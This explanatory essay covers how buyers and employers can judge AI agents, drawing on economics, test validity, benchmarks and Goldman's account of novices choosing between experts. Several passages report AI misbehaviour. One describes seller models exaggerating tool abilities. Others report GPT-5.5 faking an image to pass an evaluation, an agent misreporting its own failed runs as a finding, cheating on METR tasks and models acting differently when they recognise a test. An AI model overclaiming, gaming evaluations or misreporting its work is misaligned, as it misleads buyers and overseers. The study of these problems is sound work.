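The tools were identical, so the buyers lost nothing by choosing the boastful one. The models were also older, and some others resist boasts better. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents bought from simulated restaurants and contractors, some of which listed invented awards or customer numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to the businesses that made false claims. A buyer that ignores boasts still needs some other basis for its choice, and in a separate test every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time.

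Tang and colleagues measured how much false descriptions of tools harm buyers. They put ten real tools on each of two platforms and ran every tool on 360 questions beforehand, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. The buyers, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions. The sellers rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds, using a prompt that did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

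All five seller models added claims that their tools did not meet, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash went far beyond its evidence. By the end, about half of what its descriptions claimed did not appear in the output it had seen. The sellers also copied one another until their descriptions looked alike, and buyers took whichever tool was listed first for 61% to 79% of questions. Buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from about 89% to 30%, compared with 28% for a random choice. One tool, a database of seller contacts, could answer none of the questions, and buyers chose it only in rounds when its description presented it as a product-data tool.

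Cheap-talk theory predicts this outcome for all five seller models, since they faced the same incentive. But with the other four, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it started, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher. Descriptions that listed a tool's fields more fully helped buyers choose. The theory therefore needs qualifying, because cheap talk can carry information if the writers show restraint.

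But a buyer can't count on that restraint, because the vendor chooses the model and writes its instructions. Gemini's exaggeration became mild when Tang and colleagues added a sentence asking for accurate claims, and grew when they instead told it that revenue depended entirely on being selected. The most capable Amazon tool also lost share under three of the four more restrained models, falling from about 63% of purchases to 49%, 47% and 21%. A real market would also give buyers prices, names and reviews, so descriptions would probably matter less there than in this experiment.

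There is some evidence that models would change what they claim if the rewards for false claims changed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examined markets in which agents reported their preferences. The agents were almost entirely truthful under a rule that made honesty the best strategy, but misreported their preferences under a rule that rewarded misreporting. The results varied by model in some settings. The agents were reporting what they wanted, not what they could do, so this is only indirect evidence about claims of ability.

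### Signalling and screening

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes an employer who cannot observe applicants' ability. If able people find education easier than others do, a degree can distinguish them even if the course taught them nothing useful. Economists call it signalling when a candidate does something that would take a worse candidate too much effort to imitate.

Mittal suggests that a listing should give an agent's success rate together with the test behind it, the number of tasks, the date, the agent's version and an expiry date. A bare figure of 91% costs no more to invent than the words "highly accurate". A result that others can reproduce is harder to fake, provided somebody is willing to repeat the test. (The format of such a certificate is a separate question.)

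In screening, the relying party moves first. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) showed how an insurer that cannot observe its customers' risks can learn about them by offering a choice of policies. Customers who expect few claims accept partial cover at a low price, while riskier ones pay more for full cover. A relying party can also screen agents by setting tasks with known answers, or by asking an independent examiner to do so if it has reason to think the examiner is honest.

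Suppose that a buyer gives every agent ten such tasks and accepts those that get at least eight right. If the tasks are independent, an agent with success rate $p$ passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

About 99% of the reliable agents pass the test, as do about 17% of the poor ones. If the two kinds apply in equal numbers, 86% of those that pass are reliable. Work from an agent that has passed is then worth about 8.99 on average, so buyers can pay reliable agents more than their cost of 8 and keep them in the market. The test lowers the share of applicants that must be reliable for this to happen from 57% to about 18%. If only one applicant in ten were reliable, most of those that passed would be poor agents, and the reliable ones would still leave the market.

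### When overclaiming stops paying

Mittal states the condition for signals or tests to separate the two kinds of agent. Let $g$ be what an agent gains when buyers take it for a reliable one, $c_H$ what a reliable agent pays to prove itself, and $c$ the extra amount a poor agent must pay to produce the same proof. Reliable agents will prove themselves and poor ones will not bother to fake it if

$$c_H \le g \quad\text{and}\quad c_H + c > g$$

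If reliable agents lose nothing by providing proof, overclaiming stops being worthwhile when an agent would lose more by faking the proof ($c$) than it would gain ($g$), or $c > g$.

The ten-task test shows how demanding this is. Suppose candidates do the test tasks unpaid, buyers then pay full value to those who pass, and nobody checks again. A poor agent spends 40 on the test for a 17% chance of earning 9.50 instead of 6 on every later task, which is worthwhile on average if the job contains more than about 68 tasks. A reliable agent spends 80 and then earns 1.50 per task after costs, so the test is worth taking only if the job contains at least 54. The cost of the test therefore deters poor agents without deterring reliable ones only for jobs of roughly 54 to 68 tasks. In a role with 1,000 prescription renewals, poor agents would gain on average by taking the test.

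A longer test would let fewer of them through. The other option is to use reputation to take the gain away later, when the agent's results expose the overclaim. Mittal estimates that an overclaimer stands to lose roughly $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}pg$, where $p$ is now the chance of discovery in each period, $g$ is the gain per period, and $\delta$ is how much the agent values next period's income relative to this period's. At $\delta = 0.9$, this loss exceeds the gain from overclaiming for one period if $p$ is above 1/9. An agent that plans to disappear next week has a much lower $\delta$, so reputation hardly restrains it.

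### A job market that runs on reputation

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market in which agents compete on price and reputation. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Nobody can see the skills directly. The platform scores each bid as

$$U = q^{0.6}\,x^{-0.4}$$

where $q$ is the agent's reputation for that type of job, from 0 to 1, and $x$ is its price as a share of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for 90% of the budget scores 0.91. One with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 50% scores 0.97, so the platform ranks it higher, apart from a little random noise.

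Reputation comes from scores for completed jobs and from benchmark tests that follow training:

$$R = \frac{r + Wa}{r + s + W}$$

Here $r$ is the sum of the agent's past scores and $s$ is the sum of how far each fell short of 1, with older results counting for less. $a$ is the recent average for all agents on that type of job, and $W$ is its weight. A newcomer has no results, so it starts at the average. If the average is 0.7 and $W$ is 1, a newcomer that scores 0.2 on its first job drops from 0.7 to 0.45.

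A good reputation did not guarantee work. Of the eight language models, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, mainly by bidding low. GPT-5 came second with 14.2%, although its average reputation was only 2.80 out of 5. A simple fixed strategy had a higher reputation, 3.33, but won only 5.2%. When the platform revealed earlier winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. When it tied pay to the quality of the work, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale.

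Agents in the market also benefited from assessing themselves accurately. In a comparison of prompts, agents told to weigh their reputation against their real chances of winning had an average market share of 14.8%, against 10.2% for those that were not. They had a reason to assess themselves honestly because they used the estimate to choose their own bids and training, not to persuade a client.

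Conditions in the simulation favour reputation. Agents cannot describe themselves in words, so they cannot exaggerate their abilities in a listing. In the main experiments, the benchmark after training measures an agent's hidden skill exactly, which no real test can do. The set of agents is also fixed, so none can escape a bad record by returning under another name.

### New agents, discarded names and replaced models

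Even a good agent starts without a record. Chiu and colleagues mention several marketplaces for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig and Dotblack. They say entry is cheap and verification is limited, so clients struggle to identify capable agents that haven't yet built up a history of work. Starting newcomers at the average rating, as in the simulation, gives good ones a chance but overrates bad ones. Starting them at the bottom protects clients but recreates Akerlof's problem for newcomers, because a reliable one may have to work below cost until it has a record. A test is more useful here than reputation, since it doesn't depend on past customers.

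A bad record does little harm to an agent that can discard its name. The agent whose reputation fell to 0.45 could register again and return to 0.7. New names also make tests less reliable. A poor agent has a 17% chance of passing the ten-task test on a single attempt, but about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five attempts under five names, and 84% in ten. A platform can make this harder by charging for entry or by attaching results to the company behind an agent instead of the agent's name. Companies can also re-register under new names, but that takes more effort than opening another account. Mittal concedes that a trust system built on top of the protocols may not solve the problem where identities are disposable or where nobody can construct a credible test.

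A seller can also keep the name and listing but replace the model behind them. In the example, swapping a reliable agent for a poor one saves 4 per task, while buyers keep paying for the old agent's record. Reputation is slow to reflect the swap. In one setting that Chiu and colleagues used, each new result multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.85, so the old record keeps about half its weight after four more results. Mittal proposes that evidence should expire whenever the version changes, but a seller who swaps models secretly won't announce a new version. Repeating the ten-task test with fresh tasks would catch a poor replacement about 83% of the time and wrongly reject a reliable agent about 1% of the time.

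Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool returned beside its description. Good sellers would welcome such records, and buyers could treat a missing record as a reason for doubt. This should work well for a tool that either returns a price or does not. It is harder for contract review, because a platform can see that an agent delivered a summary without knowing whether the summary is right.

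### Warranties, bonds and liability

A claim is cheap talk only if the claimant loses nothing by making it falsely. A seller can give a warranty, which promises payment if the agent fails, or lodge a bond, which is money it forfeits if the agent fails. Courts can impose a similar loss through liability. The size of the payment can then reveal what the seller believes about its own agent.

When each failure costs the buyer a further 5, the buyer can offer 9 for a success and nothing for a failure, and require the seller to pay 5 whenever the agent fails. A seller with a reliable agent can expect to earn $0.95 \times 9 - 0.05 \times 5 - 8 = 0.30$ per task. With a poor agent, the expected return is $0.60 \times 9 - 0.40 \times 5 - 4 = -0.60$, so a seller who knows that its agent is poor will refuse the contract. At this price, any penalty between 3.50 and 11 has the same effect. Below 3.50,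 sellers can profit from poor agents, and above 11, they lose money even on reliable ones.

This is a strong reply to the lemons argument, since the buyer doesn't need to understand the agent. But it assumes that the seller knows how good its agent is. A seller who sincerely believes that its poor agent succeeds 95% of the time will accept the contract. With costs of only 4, it expects to earn $0.95 \times 9 - 0.05 \times 5 - 4 = 4.30$ per task, but it will lose 0.60. The evidence on overconfidence makes this realistic, and Mittal regards honest error as the characteristic fault of agent networks. The penalty still compensates the buyer and will eventually drive the seller out, but the buyer gets no warning that the agent is poor.

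Somebody also has to establish that the agent failed, and a faulty summary of a contract may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. By then the seller may have no money. Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows how quickly that can happen to a company that is answerable for its product. A bond avoids this problem because the seller hands over the money in advance, but it also shuts out good newcomers with little capital. The most serious limit for a clinic is that compensation does not undo a wrong dose, so even with a generous bond, the clinic needs evidence of how the agent performs before the first patient depends on it.

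## From a test score to fitness for a role

A test can supply evidence that a seller's description lacks, but its direct result is a score. If an agent reviews 50 supplier contracts and gets 45 right, a company that wants to use it must still judge how well it will review next year's contracts. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a definition from the standards of three American professional bodies for education and psychology that ties validity to the proposed use of a test. The same score can therefore support one conclusion better than another. A high mark in a contract law exam is good evidence that an agent knows contract law, but weaker evidence that it can protect a company in a negotiation.

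### From answers to an appointment

Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks anyone who uses a score to write out the argument that leads from the candidate's answers to the decision, and then to check each step. For an agent that reviews contracts, the argument has four steps:

1. Scoring: the marks reflect how good the answers are. This fails if the answer key is wrong, for example because it treats a liability cap that the company accepts as a fault.
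2. Generalization: the agent would score about the same on other tasks of the same kind. This fails if the test is too short. A score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.
3. Extrapolation: performance on such tasks resembles performance in the role. This fails if the test contracts are clean and complete, while real ones arrive as crooked scans with an annex missing.
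4. Decision: the performance to be expected in the role justifies the appointment. This fails if a rare error costs more than all the correct reviews save, as one missed clause on unlimited liability might.

*Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) points out that the whole argument fails if an early assumption has no evidence behind it. Modest doubts also add up. If each of the four steps is 90% likely to hold and the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

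Each step needs its own kind of evidence. The guide *Validation of educational assessments* lists the selection and training of markers as evidence for scoring, the size and plan of the sample for generalization, and a realistic setting for extrapolation. Adding 1,000 tidy contracts to a test would make the score more precise, but it would not support extrapolation if the real contracts are untidy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks, recommends limiting the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A company that doubts the agent can review long negotiated contracts could conclude only that the agent is fit to review standard renewals.

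### Professional examinations

The best-known exam claim for an AI system concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it claimed a score "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, according to Tech Brew (2024). ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the score on the Uniform Bar Exam as 297, well above even Arizona's high threshold of 273. According to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), one of the researchers behind that figure co-founded the legal technology company Casetext, so he had a commercial reason to welcome a high score.

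Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance*, traced GPT‑4's reported 90th-percentile ranking to a comparison with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and such repeat takers score well below candidates in general. Comparisons with other groups gave much lower estimates of GPT‑4's percentile.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on essays |
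|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 69th at most | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the researchers had marked its essays, which casts some doubt on its overall score of 297. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile.

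The right group to compare GPT-4 with depends on what somebody wants to conclude. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring first-time candidates, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. For a licence, the percentiles matter little, because candidates only need to reach the pass mark, and GPT-4's score of 297 is high enough in every jurisdiction. It is harder to establish whether a pass means the same for a machine as for a person.

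Bar examiners can learn a lot from two days of questions because they already know a good deal about the candidates. Nearly all the candidates have been to law school, and they can remember what a client said yesterday, ask when something is unclear and notice that a page is missing. The exam tests little of this and doesn't need to, since people who know enough law to pass usually have these abilities too. That link may not hold for a language model, which may have read thousands of practice questions with their answers and never handled a client's file.

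The AGENTABSTAIN results suggest that an AI agent can have the skill to do a task without the judgement to hold back when it should. A lawyer who can draft a good termination notice will normally see when a contract gives no right to terminate, but an examiner has to test an agent for both the skill and the judgement.

A lawyer's mistakes affect only that lawyer's clients, but thousands of firms may use the same model, so a weakness the exam missed would affect all of them at once. Failing the exam is much stronger evidence that a model is unfit for the role than passing is that it's fit, because a model that doesn't know the law can hardly apply it.

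### When people have to use the answers

Even a correct answer does not help a person who cannot use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomized study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

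| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms the model needed, and some did not take up a relevant condition the model suggested. A test of the model alone would have missed both problems, because the model would have received the full scenario and been scored on its own answer.

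The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Trained staff might make better use of the same answers, so the result does not carry over directly to a clinic where a physician reads the agent's drafts. It is still a strong reason to test an agent together with the kind of people who will use it.

### Tests built from real work

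Some researchers have tried to narrow the gap between test and role by building tests from real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations in each sector that have the highest total earnings and are done mostly on computers. For each occupation, experienced professionals wrote at least 30 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote from a price list. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

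Experts from the same occupation graded the 220 tasks in the published part by comparing unlabelled work from the AI and a professional. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed 71% of the time, so a good deal depended on taste or judgement. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, report 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro by February 2026.

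More recent GDPval figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The company now has an internal follow-up, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, but gives neither model's score.

A rate of wins and ties also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged it usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten, so a little under 2% of all its work was catastrophic. At that rate,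 an agent would produce about 18 catastrophic results in 1,000 cases.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests AI systems on projects that people have already completed. The researchers bought work samples from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, added a few from elsewhere and kept 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans and data analysis. A project took the freelancer 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators judged by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

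The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but the higher figure is weak evidence that they could tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. Nearly all the AI work failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

At the index's launch, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from the scaffold. Agents in the first evaluations had an hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. A buyer who runs the same model in a simpler scaffold should expect it to complete fewer projects to that standard.

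GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest reasoning setting, but on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require images, video or 3D models. A relying party therefore has to check which work a benchmark covers before connecting its score to a role, even if the benchmark is described as testing "real work".

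Both benchmarks also leave out much of an ordinary job:

- GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a firm's own software or communication between people. Its published tasks touch 208 of the 1,470 duties that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.
- The Remote Labor Index excludes work with clients, work in teams and work whose results take time to appear. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.
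- Both provide the necessary information at the start, and the agent delivers its work without any discussion.

That last omission probably inflates the agents' scores. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. APEX-Agents, a benchmark that Brand and Burnham also reviewed, is more like an office in this respect. It covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes irrelevant files and half-finished projects with the material the agent needs. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, but the three benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the lower score to the mess alone.

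An employer can avoid some of this guesswork by testing agents on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using tasks from Epoch AI that included graphic design and research planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. Hong and colleagues count a 65% score as a failed task, because a person must still find and fix what is wrong. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A reader who trusted the whole report because most of it was sound would have accepted this finding too.

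In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. But models do cross such thresholds. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Faults in the test

A benchmark's scoring can also fail, however closely its tasks resemble a job. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task coding benchmark from which Barkan and colleagues drew some of their tasks. The audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found two separate problems.

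A test is contaminated when a model's training data includes material from it. Leading models had already been trained on some of the test problems. A model that has memorized a published repair can reproduce it without being able to repair a similar fault in a company's private code, so its score no longer predicts how well it will do on such code. Making the test longer doesn't help if the added tasks are public too.

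The other problem was a faulty answer key. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that has seen the original repair may reproduce that detail, and can then outscore a model that solves every task correctly without having seen the answers.

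OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark from which Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks, raised similar concerns. If a test rejects a correct repair, a justified estimate of success looks like overconfidence. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the gap between confidence and results in Kaddour and colleagues' study, though they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

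Automated markers also make errors. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3% of them respectively. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A marker has to open the 3D file to catch this. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a relying party could use such a tool to compare candidates but not to decide whether one has reached a pass mark.

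The rules for counting cheating can matter even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all three are based on the same attempts.

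METR does not regard these figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anyone deciding whether to appoint an agent should count cheating as at least a failure, because the client receives work that looks finished but is not. Even the lowest figure, 11 hours, would not mean that the agent can do every kind of work that takes a person that long. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, so human working time was a poor guide to difficulty for agents. AI systems can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

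### A test for an agent that reviews supplier contracts

Suppose a manufacturer receives 600 supplier contracts a year. It wants an agent to compare each draft with the company's standard terms, list the differences and advise a purchasing manager whether to accept the contract, renegotiate it or send it to a lawyer. The agent can read the company's contract files and write reports, but it cannot sign or send anything. The figures in this example are invented.

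**Job analysis.** The company first needs to know what the work consists of. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* describes a validity argument for TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, that added a step for defining the domain the test should represent. The company's lawyers do this by going through last year's contracts and recording what each one required and what a mistake would have cost. They find that 70% were renewals and standard orders, 20% were negotiated agreements and 10% were unusual contracts with missing annexes, contradictory documents, foreign law or clauses on personal data.

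The lawyers also watch how reviewers spend their day. Some of the work isn't recorded in the contracts, such as calling the purchasing manager to ask why a late delivery would matter. The company leaves that work to people because it has no good way to test an agent on it.

**Task sample.** The test uses 120 recent contracts from the company's files. None has ever been public, and the developer does not see them. Sixty are routine, 30 negotiated and 30 unusual. The share of unusual contracts is larger than in real work because a sample that matched real work would include only 12, too few to learn much from. The company leaves the bad scans and duplicate files as they are.

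Two lawyers write the answer key independently and a third settles their disagreements. When the agent's review differs from the key, a lawyer checks both versions without knowing which is which. If the key is wrong, the company corrects it and marks everybody again.

**Pass mark.** A review is correct if it lists every important difference from the standard terms and invents none. The company gives the same contracts to its present reviewers, who get 91% right, and sets a pass mark of 90% for each type of contract. The agent then produces these results:

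| Type of contract | Share of real work | Correct reviews | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| Negotiated | 20% | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Unusual | 10% | 18 of 30 | 60% |

The agent's average score, weighted by each contract type's share of the real work, is about 92%. If the company had applied a single pass mark of 90% to that average, it would have given the agent every contract, including the unusual ones, on which it fails two times in five. The agent only just passes on negotiated contracts, and its score of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 97%.

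**Critical errors.** Some mistakes should fail the agent whatever its average. The lawyers choose four:

- It misses a clause that makes the company's liability unlimited.
- It misses an automatic renewal or a deadline for ending the contract.
- It cites a clause that does not exist.
- It treats an incomplete contract as complete.

Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, has a comparable rule. IBTimes UK reports that a material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score to zero on the main measure.

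Suppose the agent makes no critical error on the 90 routine and negotiated contracts. An agent that makes such errors in 5% of contracts would have only about a 1% chance of this result. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 40% chance, and it would make roughly five critical errors in a year's 540 contracts of these types. The test can therefore rule out a very dangerous agent but not a moderately dangerous one. The company also needs supervised practice, and the number of supervised cases required is a separate calculation.

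The purchasing managers also take part, because they will act on the reports. Each manager reads several of the agent's reports on contracts with known problems and decides what to do. If managers accept contracts that the agent correctly marked for renegotiation, the company must change the reports or train the managers before it relies on the agent's score.

**Conditions of use.** These results support a narrower role than the company intended. The agent reviews routine contracts, and a lawyer checks a random sample of its reports. For negotiated contracts, the agent writes a draft and a lawyer reads the whole contract. Unusual contracts go straight to a lawyer. The appointment specifies the model, its version, the scaffold and the edition of the standard terms. If any of these changes, the company repeats the test with contracts the agent has not seen.

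The agent treated some unusual contracts as ordinary, so the company uses a separate program to identify such contracts by checking for missing attachments, foreign law and references to personal data. That program needs a test too. If it catches 27 of the 30 unusual contracts in the sample, about six of the 60 that arrive each year will still reach the agent.

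## Judging a candidate that knows more than its examiners

The manufacturer could test its agent because it employed lawyers who knew the right answers. A small firm with no lawyer could not have written the answer key, yet it may need the agent more. Patients have the same difficulty when they choose a doctor, and philosophers have discussed it since antiquity.

### The true doctor and the pretender

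In Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927, Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a general knowledge of what people know and don't know. Socrates asks whether somebody who had this knowledge, but knew no medicine, could tell a real doctor from a pretender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes somebody a doctor is knowledge of health and disease.
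2. Anyone who wants to test a doctor must therefore look at what he says and does about health and disease, and judge whether his words are true and his actions right.
3. Only a person with medical knowledge can judge that.
4. So a person without medical knowledge cannot tell a true doctor from a pretender.

Critias accepts every step. Socrates leaves the general knowledge only one possible use, helping someone who has also learned medicine to examine other doctors. Similarly, specialists in testing AI systems can improve an examination in contract law, but they need a lawyer to tell them which answers are right.

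The third premise is the one to doubt. A patient can't judge a diagnosis but can often tell whether the fever has gone.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks this evidence sometimes justifies a choice but often doesn't.

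A novice usually cannot assess the technical premises of an argument. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce them.

A fluent defence is evidence of competence only to the extent that incompetent candidates can't give one. Suppose half the candidates are competent, and 95% of those can defend their answers fluently. If only 20% of the incompetent ones can do the same, a fluent defence raises the probability of competence from 50% to 83%. If 90% of them can, the probability rises only to 51%. Language models are probably much closer to the second case, because they can fluently defend a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

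Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the example of a murder suspect with a detailed, consistent alibi. A detective believes the story partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, a reason that doesn't apply if the suspect is a superintelligence. Training may make this problem worse. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers train models to win human approval, the remaining errors are mostly ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

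A relying party can learn more by having a second system attack the argument and watching for unanswered objections. This helps less when the judge knows very little about the subject. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even after hearing AI systems debate it.

Agreement among experts looks like stronger evidence, but Goldman shows that it may add nothing. Let $H$ be the statement in dispute, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each believing it. The novice should multiply the odds on $H$ by

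$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction measures how strongly the first expert's opinion supports $H$, and the right-hand fraction measures how much the second expert's opinion adds. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when $H$ is false as when it is true, the right-hand fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose slavish followers add nothing to the guru's word, however many of them there are.

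Suppose a novice thinks a statement is 50% likely to be true and consults systems that each judge statements correctly 80% of the time. One system's endorsement raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%. If the second system is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 80%. If the second system agrees with the first in 95% of the cases where the first is right and in 80% of those where it is wrong, the second endorsement raises the probability to only about 83%.

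AI systems from different developers may be less independent than they seem, because they learn from much of the same text and by similar methods. Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared training leads systems to make the same errors, though they do not measure how often. The coding study by Kaddour and colleagues provides some evidence, since its three models usually made the same prediction and were usually all wrong. A second system's opinion is more useful if the relying party withholds the first system's answer from it and asks for a different kind of check, such as a new experiment.

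Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it already accepts. An AI grader built on the candidate's own model is therefore a poor appraiser. Goldman also extends trust from proven experts to the people they train. There is less reason to extend it from a tested model to the next version, because training that improves one skill can weaken another.

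A candidate's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests rarely settles the choice between AI candidates, because nearly all of them have a seller, and a candidate with no reason to mislead anyone may still be incompetent.

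Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. Somebody who keeps getting such questions right must know something a novice doesn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands.

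The novice still needs a comparison, because most colds clear up by themselves and a pretender who treated only colds would have an excellent record. Goldman allows for this by asking whether treated patients or machines recover faster than untreated ones.

A track record is easier to obtain for an AI candidate than for a person. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to look up the records of rival witnesses. But an examiner can create a record for an AI system in an afternoon by giving it, without web access, several hundred questions whose answers became known after its training ended. The record is evidence only about questions of that kind.

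### When checking is easier than producing

Socrates' argument fails wherever somebody can check a result without the knowledge needed to produce it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that $83 \times 97 = 8051$. A program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, whoever wrote it. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it but will notice when it blows cold air again.

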